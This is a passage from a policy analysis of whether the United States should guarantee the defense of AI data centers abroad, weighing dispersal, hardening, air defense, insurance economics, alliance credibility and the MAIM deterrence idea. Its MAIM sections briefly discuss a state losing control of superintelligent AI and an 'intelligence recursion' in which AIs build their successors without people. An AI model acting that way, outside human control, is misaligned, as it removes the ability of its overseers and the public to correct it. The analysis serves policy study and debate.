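An explicit promise and a vague one both depend on the adversary expecting the guarantor to respond. A third group of writers prefers denial, which means reducing what an attack on a data center can achieve. They argue that the United States should keep the compute it cannot do without at home or in safer allied countries, and that Gulf states and other exposed hosts should protect the rest with air defenses, concrete, scattered sites and copies of their data elsewhere. In their view, no one needs to threaten war over a site whose loss would do little harm.

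Few of these writers discuss a security guarantee directly. Some want the largest American projects kept out of the Gulf, while others want the region to keep building, but more safely.

### Keeping vital compute at home

The argument for keeping American AI compute at home predates the war. In *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) compared the Gulf AI deals with America's long dependence on the region's oil. They favored letting American companies build some data centers there with local partners, but not their largest and most sophisticated ones. They would have limited Emirati companies to enough chips to train models a generation behind the best.

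One suggestion was to build in Australia, Canada, Finland or Norway if permits held up construction in the United States. All four already have defense treaties with the United States, so moving compute there would not require a new defense commitment. Finland is not far from danger, though, since it has a long border with Russia.

In June 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues repeated the argument, citing Iran's strikes as evidence. The United States had spent heavily to bring some chipmaking home from a geopolitical hotspot, and they saw no sense in moving the next critical technology to another one. They still want American companies to work with the Gulf states, but without relying on them too much.

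Advocates of military restraint object on different grounds, arguing that alignment with Washington brought on the attacks. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* points out that Gulf companies had to give up Chinese equipment to get American chips. It also cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran. The article argues that Washington should consult its partners before using commercial computing on their soil for military operations.

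The point about alignment with the United States is stronger than the one about military use. The reports about Claude do not show that any of this military work ran in the Gulf, but Iran may have believed that it did, or may not have cared. If American ties helped make these sites targets, a public American guarantee could make them even more attractive targets.

### What the war did to the economics

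Building in the Gulf does not seem to be much cheaper, so companies may have little financial reason to accept the danger. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compared a 100-megawatt site in the UAE with one in the United States and found similar total costs, though energy was cheaper in the United States. The comparison left out the time needed to connect a site to the grid, which was shorter in the UAE.

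Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled what a 100-megawatt data center would be worth over its life in each of ten countries. They counted income and costs over twelve years of operation and added a final value of eight times average annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. They discounted future money by about 6 percent a year after inflation, so later income counts for less. Their estimate for an American site is roughly $10 billion.

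| Scenario | Construction delay | Rise in construction costs other than computing equipment | Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital spending | Value of an Emirati site compared with an American one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Prolonged war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

Most of the loss comes from the delay, because a full site initially brings in nearly $200 million a month. In the model, a six-month delay at an American site costs about $350 million, roughly the Emirates' entire lead before the war.

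Higher construction costs matter less because chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80 percent of a data center's total cost, and their prices are about the same everywhere. PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) gives an average construction cost of $10.7 million per megawatt, excluding chips. At that rate, a 10 percent increase would add about $107 million to the cost of a 100-megawatt site.

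The insurance assumption seems to favor the Emirates. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that Gulf war insurance rose to $5 million for $100 million of coverage after the fighting began, or 5 percent, which is ten times the rate in their short-war case. A company that fully insured a $4 billion site for a year at that rate would pay $200 million, about a month's income, though it might insure only part of the site or wait for prices to fall.

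Other assumptions favor the United States. The model gives every country the same revenue, with each chip renting for $10 an hour at first and in use 70 percent of the time. In the model, 5 percent more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5 percent. An Emirati site would close the short-war gap if it earned 1 percent more than an American one, perhaps because it was closer to customers in South Asia.

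The model also counts money in whole years, so an extra month of delay can sometimes make a site look more valuable by pushing chip purchases into the next year. A difference of 1.7 percent is too small to rely on. The 7.8 percent loss in a prolonged war is more convincing. Neither scenario includes the cost of fortifying the site.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) uses the short-war case to argue that returns in the Emirates will probably be lower than in the United States. Two of its authors helped build the model, so the article is not an independent estimate. It adds that war may drive away skilled workers. By one estimate, about 15 percent of the AI talent in the Emirates was educated there, compared with nearly 70 percent in the United States.

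So far, the delays may be smaller than the model assumes. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that the developer of the Abu Dhabi campus said in September that it would still deliver the first 200 megawatts in the last quarter of 2026.

Critics of the Gulf deals see high insurance prices as useful because they steer companies toward safer places. An American guarantee that lowered those prices would encourage companies to build more AI infrastructure that the United States would be committed to defending.

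### Copies and backup sites

Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, says copying data to another region is the cheapest protection. He advises storing copies farther away, even though keeping them in the same region usually costs less (Jones, 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*).

A copy saves the data, but a service keeps running only if a second site has the same software, receives constant updates and has enough free machines to take over. In *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*, Marks says Gulf governments should be able to move critical AI systems to allied countries within minutes. Contracts would settle the technical and legal arrangements beforehand, because some Gulf laws require sensitive data to stay in the country. Marks also wants hospitals, emergency services and visa offices to keep backup systems that do not use AI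 at all.

Spare capacity for AI is expensive because a company running a large model for millions of people may need thousands of extra chips, while a bank can rent a few extra servers for its payment system. The AI company's spare chips must either sit idle until an attack or be taken from other customers when one happens.

Atalan proposes in *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency* that Gulf states back one another up, so that a Saudi site could take over from an Emirati one. That would help after a fire or a limited strike, but Iran attacked several Gulf states at once. Atalan also recommends backup capacity in countries such as India, Singapore and the United States. Within a couple of weeks, some companies had inquired about up to 500 megawatts of capacity at Indian data centers.

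Semafor reported in March that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates were also exploring "digital embassies" abroad, under a legal arrangement similar to Estonia's in Luxembourg. But distant backups still depend on cables. Marks notes that damage to four cables in the Red Sea in 2024 disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East.

### Concrete, burial and the Emirati redesign

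EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) lists nets and drone jammers among the cheaper forms of physical protection, and missile interceptors and underground construction among the more expensive. Walls and blast-resistant panels fall in between. Fattah and colleagues report that these might add 5 to 7 percent to the cost of a site, though the estimate comes from a company that sells such panels.

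Underground construction in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice the price of building above ground, according to figures Jones got from Larry Hall, who owns a bunker company. At that price, a shelter for a data center the size of a Manhattan block might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers.

Hall thinks an underground data center would take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years for an ordinary one. The delay could easily cost more than the concrete. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site $543 million.

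The Emirates may use most of these methods. Its 5-gigawatt project was planned for a 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi. In September, The Straits Times reported that the project would now probably become a network of data centers across the country, citing four people familiar with the plans who spoke to Reuters. The 1-gigawatt first phase would stay where it is, with added protection from air attack.

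Officials are considering putting some of the other sites underground. Facilities holding the most sensitive data, including military data, might go inside mountains in the north and northeast of the mostly flat country. Officials are also considering measures such as interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and backup cooling. Reuters could not find out how close the plan was to being final or what it would cost. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review.

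The first phase is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war. Data center companies used to be advised not to build near military bases. Mehdi Paryavi, who heads an industry body, told Computer Weekly in *How geopolitical instability could reshape Gulf datacentre investments and sovereign AI strategies* that bases may soon need to be advised to stay away from data centers.

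### Air defense and American forces

Gulf states already defend refineries and desalination plants, and Marks argues that they should protect data centers the same way. Much of that protection now involves American forces. In October 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, described Middle East Air Defence, or Mead, a regional network that links American and partner countries' systems in real time. According to The National, he called it the "largest air-defence umbrella in the world" and said it had helped intercept thousands of Iranian missiles and drones. Days earlier, a Houthi attack on Riyadh's main airport had killed 13 people and wounded more than 300.

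Soliman thinks these defenses make protecting data centers quite feasible. By his figures, about 93 percent of Iran's ballistic missiles and 95 percent of its drones had failed to hit anything by early May.

These rates are less reassuring for a single building that one or two drones might disable. If each drone independently has a 5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 20 has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through. A well-defended site might do better, but a large group of drones arriving together could overwhelm its defenses. The Brookings researchers doubt that jammers, interceptors and reinforced buildings would reliably stop sustained swarms of cheap drones. In July, after Iran claimed new missile strikes, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centers in Bahrain, according to Fattah and colleagues.

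Soliman writes that governments could put air-defense batteries around the largest data centers or rely on a national system that also covers cities and bases. The national system may cost more because a whole country is harder to defend than a few points. Dispersal makes the first option less attractive because ten smaller sites need more batteries than a single campus, although an attacker would gain less by hitting any one of them.

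Relying on air defense could also create something close to a guarantee without anyone announcing it, even under a policy of "no new guarantee." If American crews help protect a data center and Iran kills some of them, a president will face the pressure to respond that Kennedy described to de Gaulle. The crews and interceptors also cannot protect anything else while they are deployed there.

Its supporters can answer that American troops were in the Gulf long before the data centers, and that shooting down a drone does not oblige the president to bomb the country that launched it. This answer is most convincing when the host buys and operates the batteries itself. It is weaker for a network like Mead, where the host's defenses depend partly on American forces.

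### Training is harder to scatter

Dispersal suits cloud services and finished models, because a company can run copies in several places. Training a large model is harder to disperse, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results and work best close together. A company can train across several campuses if it has very fast links between them, but this adds cost and complexity. It can also save its progress elsewhere so that a strike erases only the latest work, but it would still lose the chips.

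The United States could keep its biggest training clusters at home and leave smaller sites abroad to answer users' requests. This would protect American AI development fairly well, but it would disappoint Gulf governments that want to train leading models themselves.

Some of the sites that answer requests could also move to safer places. Soliman objects that the Gulf is closer to South Asia, with a round-trip delay of 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the US East Coast. The extra delay could matter for live translation or a remotely controlled robot. Few people would notice it in a chatbot that takes several seconds to write an answer, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues think such delays are unimportant for most current uses of AI.

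### Whether exposed partners would turn to China

David Sacks, then advising Trump on AI, argued that withholding chips from Gulf states would push them toward China, according to Fast Company's *Can Trump's AI diplomacy succeed or is it doomed to fail* (2025). An article in Foreign Policy warned that China would quickly fill the gap if the United States turned away from the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Gulf leaders might also turn to China if Washington sold them chips but refused to help protect them.

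Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy replied in 2025 that China could not make a better offer because it could not produce enough advanced AI chips for itself. In 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected Chinese production of AI chips to reach only 1 to 2 percent of the American level that year. The Emirates has also shown little sign of leaving. Soliman reports that its ambassador in Washington said in May that it was "all in on American tech".

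Besides chips, a frightened government might want data centers that are less likely to be attacked. Responsible Statecraft notes that Iran did not target Chinese data centers in the Gulf. A Gulf minister could reasonably decide to keep hospital records on a slower Chinese system rather than a faster American one that Iran has threatened to bomb.

Close ties with the Gulf states do not necessarily keep Chinese companies from using their data centers either. Just Security points out that the July export rule removed limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centers in the Emirates, because those limits were conditions of licenses that Emirati buyers no longer need. The United States could restore such conditions without promising to defend the data centers. Gulf governments would dislike that, but they will have few other sources of advanced chips in large quantities until China can make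 many more.

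## The case for keeping AI projects open to attack

A fourth group of writers thinks it would be a mistake to protect one kind of AI project from attack. If a country is building an AI that could let it dominate every other country, they want its rivals to keep the ability to stop it. Air defenses, concrete and backup sites would weaken that ability by making an attack on a data center less likely to succeed.

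*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out this view and names it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might be able to disarm its rivals or might lose control of the AI. Either outcome would threaten everyone else's survival. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a government that expects this has much less reason to try.

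Hendrycks and his co-authors think great powers can already cripple one another's AI projects and should preserve this vulnerability.

### The ladder

A rival would start with mild measures and turn to harsher ones if those failed. The first two columns below follow the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The last column applies NATO's existing promises to a data center in Norway and is not from that paper.

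| Step | What the rival does | Would NATO's guarantee apply in Norway? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Watches the project's progress | No |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly spoils a training run or damages equipment | Possibly, if anyone discovers it |
| Overt cyberattack | Shuts down cooling or power | Case by case |
| Physical strike | Hits the data center with missiles or drones | Yes |
| Broader hostilities | Threatens or attacks things unrelated to AI | Yes, if there is an armed attack on a member |

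Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear in advance, so that a rival can recognize a hacked cooling system as a warning. They advise building large AI data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill few people. They also want states to distinguish dangerous projects from sites that only run consumer services, and to spare the consumer sites. They oppose hardening that would protect a dangerous project from attack. By the same reasoning, the Emirates' idea of putting data centers inside mountains would become alarming if one of those centers trained a leading model.

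Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that sabotage would be most clearly justified by an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI with no people involved. A small lead could then grow very quickly.

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practicing MAIM acts first, and its sabotage can work even if nobody learns who did it. Five months before the 2026 war, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force.

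*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows with a formula why nuclear standoffs can be stable. A first strike is worthwhile only if the value of the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / π, where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the upfront loss from acting. With invented values of 1,000 for D and 10 for I, the prize must exceed 1,020 if the strike has an even chance of working, and 9,100 if the chance is one in ten. Weapons that can survive a first strike lower π, which makes it fairly safe to wait. There is no such protection in the paper's model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks), because the winner dominates the loser so completely that the loser cannot retaliate.

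### A training cluster in Norway

Hendrycks and his co-authors do not discuss projects on an ally's territory, so the Norwegian example that follows extends their argument, and they might not accept all of it. The closest published point is in Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate. Delaney writes that people who would rather see the United States race for superintelligence than accept MAIM should want the country to commit credibly to severe retaliation for sabotage. A guarantee over allied compute would extend that commitment abroad.

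Suppose an American company is using a cluster in Norway to train a model that could automate the company's AI research, and Chinese hackers shut down the cluster's cooling. The chips switch off before they burn, nobody is hurt, and the company loses two months.

If the United States had declared that it would treat such a hack as an armed attack, China would have had to risk war to gain those two months, and might well have decided against it. The guarantee would then have protected the data center, but it would also have removed the restraint that MAIM was supposed to place on the project inside it.

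But the guarantee would be least reliable when the stakes were highest. Like retaliation in the nuclear formula, it raises the amount an attacker must stand to gain for an attack to be worthwhile. That should be enough to protect an ordinary commercial site. It may not stop a government that believes its survival is at stake, the case for which Hendrycks and his co-authors designed MAIM. The guarantee could also encourage China to escalate. If hacking the pumps and bombing the building carry the same penalty, China has less reason to choose the hack, which may not even stop the project.

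An ambiguous policy is closer to the present position. NATO would decide whether a Chinese hack of an AI project amounted to an armed attack. Its members might respond with sanctions while asking China what it wanted, and China could demand inspections. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a similar approach for American AI systems, with a detailed, largely classified policy on how to respond to theft or sabotage and a deliberately less specific public version. The danger is that China would not know which attacks would lead NATO to intervene, and the United States would not know which training runs would lead China to attack.

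As a NATO member, Norway would necessarily have some security guarantee, but the alliance could announce that it would not treat the hacking of a frontier training cluster as an armed attack. MAIM would then restrain AI projects most strongly, but Norway would bear the damage from any attack. A rival might also disable a commercial competitor's data center and claim it had feared a superintelligence. Few governments would agree to host a cluster on those terms.

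A cluster in Japan would raise much the same problems, since the United States and Japan also decide case by case about cyberattacks. Missiles would matter more there, because China has many conventional missiles that can reach Japan and few, if any, that can reach the American mainland. China could destroy a Japanese site without launching the kind of missile that the United States might mistake for a nuclear one.

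The host may not want the project to succeed either. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even allies would have good reason to fear a recursion, because a loss of control would threaten them too. The Norwegian government could stop the training without an attack by cutting off the cluster's electricity.

### What a guarantee does to the odds

Delaney divides the forecast into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the earlier ones are true. The first is that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70 percent). The second is that China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent). The third is that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM restrains the United States.

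The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Delaney does not calculate the effect of a guarantee, but if one lowered the chances of an attack and of an American retreat to 40 percent each, the chance that MAIM works would fall to 11 percent, while the chance of a standoff would stay at 17 percent. These figures are invented, and Delaney was estimating the effect of attacks on American AI development as a whole. Still, they show that a guarantee can weaken MAIM without making a confrontation any less likely. A guarantee reduces the risk of confrontation only if it discourages the rival more than it strengthens the guarantor's resolve.

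### Whether a rival would know when to act

AI improves in small steps, whereas a missile launch is a single, unmistakable event. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask which step China would treat as its red line. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research. A company could therefore approach a recursion while building an ordinary product. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the early stages have arguably begun, since AI coding agents already do crucial work in AI engineering.

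Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. It is unclear how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no country has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid.

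They are right that a vague threat can deter, but this example also counts against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar threat in the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear posture review as a reason to think the United States could deter sabotage of its AI projects. If fear of American retaliation protects the grid, it may also protect the substation that feeds a training cluster.

MIRI would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating compute in large data centers, because outsiders can see these more easily. This would considerably widen the danger for allies, since a large cluster in Norway, for example, could become a provocation before anyone had used it to train a model.

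A rival also has to see what is happening inside the buildings. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and prepare to sabotage it, when China is only planning a national cloud service. It is just as possible to miss a real advance. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American ones, partly because of better algorithms, which satellite pictures of data centers would not have revealed.

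Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when its threat applies. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Poor visibility would cause fear in any such race, but MAIM also gives governments a reason to act on that fear. An allied site would be especially hard to judge if it answered customers' requests by day and used its spare chips to train a model at night.

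### Whether sabotage would work, and what might follow

Sabotage may only delay a project. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI developers can usually return to an earlier saved version of a model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect that better algorithms, better chips and training spread over many sites will eventually make large data centers unnecessary, so MAIM could only be temporary. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that China or the United States could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

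Hendrycks and Khoja say that today's data centers are too large and hot to put underground easily, and that protecting them would take money and time away from research. They need sabotage to hold off superintelligence only for some years, until states can agree on a system of verification.

The war in the Gulf supports both sides to some extent. Amazon's damaged sites stayed down for months, but most customers resumed work in other regions, as an AI company with spare chips elsewhere might. If those chips were spread across several allied countries, a saboteur would have to attack all of them, and more governments would have a reason to respond.

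Better security could leave rivals with only more dangerous ways to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that well-funded projects might use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses until hacking and covert sabotage stopped working. A frightened rival would then have only missiles left, and might fire them at the wrong data center. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

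Hendrycks and Khoja again blame the race rather than MAIM. They argue that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's models, so leaving it able to sabotage them could be safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this argument seriously. They are unsure whether MAIM or an unrestrained race is more likely to cause nuclear war, and they would keep deterrence as an option but put more weight on cooperation.

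### Guarantees and restraint

Mazarr proposes nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would each promise not to attack the other's AI projects, and both would make their data centers harder to disable. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when a rival would be tempted to strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down.

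A guarantee over allied compute fits these proposals much better than it fits MAIM, because it would back a promise that both sides had already made. But it would not address the fear behind MAIM. A US commitment to fight to protect the Norwegian project would hardly reassure a Chinese official who expects to lose everything if the project succeeds.

A guarantor could try to address that fear by covering allied data centers only while they remained open to inspections designed to detect a recursion. Inspectors do not yet have well-tested methods for this. The United States would also have to announce that an American project abroad would lose its protection if it failed an inspection, and a president seems very unlikely to agree to that.

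## Whether a guarantee over compute would be believed

A guarantee can deter an adversary that is not certain the guarantor will fight, as long as the adversary thinks a response is likely enough that attacking is not worth the risk.

### How likely a response has to be

Suppose an attacker gains B if nobody responds and loses C if the guarantor does. If the attacker puts the chance of a response at p, the attack is worth (1 − p)B − pC on average, so the attacker holds back when p is at least B/(B + C). With invented values of 10 for B and 90 for C, that threshold is 10 percent, so the guarantee would just barely deter an attacker who saw a 90 percent chance of no response.

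The guarantor responds to an attack when its stake in the target (S) plus what it would lose by breaking its word (R) is greater than what it would lose by fighting (F). The attacker can guess S and R fairly well, since it can see the damage and read the promise. It knows less about F, which depends partly on how much the president dreads another war. As an illustration, suppose the attacker thinks F is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 120. S + R must be at least 30 for the attacker to see a 10 percent chance of a response.

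| What the attacker hits | Stake (S) | Cost of breaking the promise (R) | Chance of a response | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center, nobody killed, no promise | 5 | 0 | 0% | No |
| Data center, nobody killed, public promise | 5 | 20 | 5% | No |
| Data center running the ally's air defenses, public promise | 25 | 20 | 25% | Yes |
| Data center where 30 American engineers die, public promise | 40 | 20 | 40% | Yes |

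An ordinary data center with few people inside is a hard case because the president's main reason for going to war would be to avoid looking unreliable after making the promise. A firmer promise, with R at 25 or more, would deter the attack in the second row, but it would also increase the guarantor's commitment to fight over a building whose loss it could easily absorb.

The guarantor could threaten something milder, such as sanctions. That threat is easier to believe because carrying it out would harm the guarantor less, but it also frightens the attacker less. If C falls to 10, the threshold rises to 50 percent. A response to a minor attack might well be that likely. But if the attack is worth 50 to the attacker, the response has to be at least 83 percent likely to deter it.

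Iran's C was low in 2026 because the United States was already bombing it. A government that fears a rival's superintelligence has much more to gain from attacking. If B is 90 and C is back at 90, that government would accept almost a 50 percent chance of war.

Backup sites make a guarantee less believable, but they also reduce the need for one. Suppose they halve the attacker's gain to 5 and cut the stake in the air-defense example from 25 to 10, because the ally's software keeps running elsewhere. The chance of a response then falls from 25 percent to 10 percent. The threshold for deterrence also falls, to about 5 percent, so the threat still works, but by a thinner margin.

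### Whether a data center sends a signal

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares two ways a leader can convince others that a government will keep a promise. A leader can tie hands by creating a penalty for backing down later, for example by making a public pledge that voters would punish the leader for abandoning. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. A leader can also sink costs by spending money up front, for example on mobilizing troops, which only a government that cared about the outcome would do.

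In the table, tying hands raises R. Sinking costs does not change R or F, but it gives the attacker a reason to revise its estimates of them. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying hands. Tying hands also raises the risk of war more, because a leader who has made it harder to back down may end up fighting. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders sometimes bluff, which the model does not explain.

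A private data center is a weak signal that the United States would defend it. An American company paid for the building because it expects to make a profit, so the expense is little evidence of what the US government would do if someone destroyed the site. Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* also considers signals with reducible costs, which the sender can partly recover later. Quek's experiments found that these can improve credibility even when the costs are small. But a data center recovers its cost by serving customers, whether or not Washington intends to defend it.

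An American-owned data center also does not force a president to respond to an attack on it. American ownership raises the stake somewhat, because the owner would certainly lobby for a response and its shareholders might be angry. This is the sound part of the Gulf governments' insurance argument. But a company with insurance and spare machines in Ohio may prefer a quick ceasefire to a retaliatory war that endangers its other sites.

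Stationing air defenses at a data center signals commitment better than placing servers there. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilizing an army both sinks costs and ties hands, the two kinds of signal Fearon describes, because the government pays for it regardless and it improves the odds of winning if war comes. An American battery beside a data center works similarly, since the government has to move it from somewhere else and its presence makes it easier to stay in the fight. Slantchev's model does allow bluffing, however, so an adversary could still wonder whether the battery would leave in a crisis.

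A declaration naming data centers could itself make it harder for the guarantor to back out. The more precise the declaration, the more breaking it would probably damage the guarantor's reputation. In a survey experiment for Leppo's University of Georgia dissertation, students there expected more reputational damage from violating a precise alliance agreement than a loose one. The result may not hold for presidents, but it does suggest a drawback to leaving the list of protected companies vague, as Harding proposes.

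Governments may refuse to make the kind of promise that would be believed. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states avoid tying their hands because they fear being drawn into the wrong war. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded flexibly enough to let members stay out, and that no member has clearly violated one, given that flexibility. States prefer to sink costs, which leaves them free to change their minds.

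Reiter's findings fit the history of Article 5 and the order on Qatar, and a compute declaration would very likely have an exit too. But an exit does not reduce R to zero, because voters and other allies may think a president has broken a promise even if a lawyer can show otherwise.

### Whether defense pacts deter attacks

In 1984 Paul Huth and Bruce Russett examined 54 crises between 1900 and 1980 in which one state threatened another and a third tried to protect it. Deterrence succeeded in 31 of them. It succeeded more often when the defender had close trade and arms ties with the threatened state and when the local balance of forces favored the defender, but a formal alliance did not improve the odds.

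The finding about trade supports the insurance argument. But Huth and Russett measured ties between whole economies, and one cloud company's campus is a small part of American commerce. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein later objected that most of the 54 cases were not genuine tests of deterrence, because there was little evidence that the supposed attacker meant to attack or that the defender had tried to stop it.

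Alliances may also look less effective than they are because of how the cases are selected. An adversary that believes in a pact will usually not start a crisis, so a study of crises contains a disproportionate number of pacts that adversaries already doubted.

Later researchers tried to avoid this problem by looking at all pairs of states, including those that never had a crisis. In a 2003 article covering 1816 to 1944, Brett Ashley Leeds found that states were less likely to start a dispute with a country whose allies had promised to defend it, and more likely to start one if other states had promised them offensive help or neutrality. *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011) reports that Leeds and Jesse Johnson examined defense agreements from 1816 to 2001 and again found that members of defense pacts were less likely to be attacked.

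The ally's characteristics also matter. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) summarizes another study by Leeds and co-authors, using data from 1816 to 2000. Having militarily strong allies was associated with 25 percent fewer disputes, and having allies with similar foreign policies was associated with 31 percent fewer. Strength and similarity can partly substitute for each other. States whose alliances required a high level of peacetime military coordination were 23 percent less likely to be targets than those whose alliances required little.

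For the Gulf, where American and local foreign policies often differ, these results favor joint planning and shared air defenses over a new announcement.

In 2015, Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers challenged the claim that defensive pacts deter, arguing that a new alliance can alarm the other side and provoke the conflict it was supposed to prevent. Leeds and Johnson replied in *Theory, data, and deterrence* that their result held under many of the changes their critics had made to the research design.

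The disagreement is hard to settle because governments usually seek allies when they are already worried. If war follows, the alliance may have provoked it, or the government may just have been right to worry. *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* re-analyzes data from both sides of the debate and finds evidence that alliances deter when the two states involved have a recent history of conflict or alliances, and provoke only when they have no such history.

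That suggests similarly worded guarantees could have different effects. Adding compute to the existing American promises to Norway or Japan would probably surprise nobody. An American promise to defend data centers in Malaysia, where the United States has made no defense commitment before, could alarm China, particularly because Chinese companies use some of the machines.

The overall statistical relationship also depends on which alliances a researcher counts. In *Alliances and War*, Williams ran a simple test on 1816 to 2014 and found no significant relationship between defensive alliances and who started conflicts, but suspects the test was too crude. Johnson and Leeds, for example, had excluded secret pacts and pacts that would not have applied against the particular challenger. Their approach seems better for this purpose, since a promise cannot deter an adversary that has never heard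 of it, but having to sort alliances this much is a reason not to rely heavily on any one percentage. Benson's results, which were clearer for conditional promises than for ambiguous ones, call for the same caution.

These studies are all about promises to defend countries, and none separately examines a promise to defend one kind of privately owned building. They therefore give more reason to expect that a guarantee would be believed for a data center in Osaka, which an ordinary defense treaty already covers, than for one in Abu Dhabi.

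### Soldiers as a tripwire

Schelling made much the same argument about the West Berlin garrison that Kennedy made to de Gaulle about American troops in Europe. The garrison was far too small to stop the Soviet army, but its soldiers could die, and Schelling thought the conflict could not stop with their deaths. Strategists call a force like this a tripwire.

According to *The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast, 2021), historians have since found no plan to invade West Berlin, even as a contingency, in the Soviet and East German archives, so the garrison there may have had nothing to deter.

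They think Korea is more informative. In March 1949, when Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South, Stalin's first question was how many American troops were there. Kim said there were as many as 20,000, alongside a South Korean army he put at 60,000, and Stalin declined. By September, North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained, which was enough for a tripwire but too few to slow an invasion. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, after Kim had persuaded him that it would be over within days.

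The same documents weaken the case for treating Acheson's speech about the American defense perimeter as a precedent for an explicit guarantee. Soviet and Chinese officials privately called the speech a "smokescreen" and seem to have paid more attention to how quickly American reinforcements could arrive than to the line he drew.

Reiter and Poast also doubt that soldiers' deaths force a president to act. In autumn 1941, German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 people. Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, there was no great public outcry, and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent. After Americans died in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually withdrew from both places.

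Survey experiments support the same conclusion, though they do find some effect. Michael Tomz asked respondents about a president who threatened to expel an invader and then did nothing. They disapproved more strongly when they read that 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found a similar effect in Britain when respondents read that four pilots had died.

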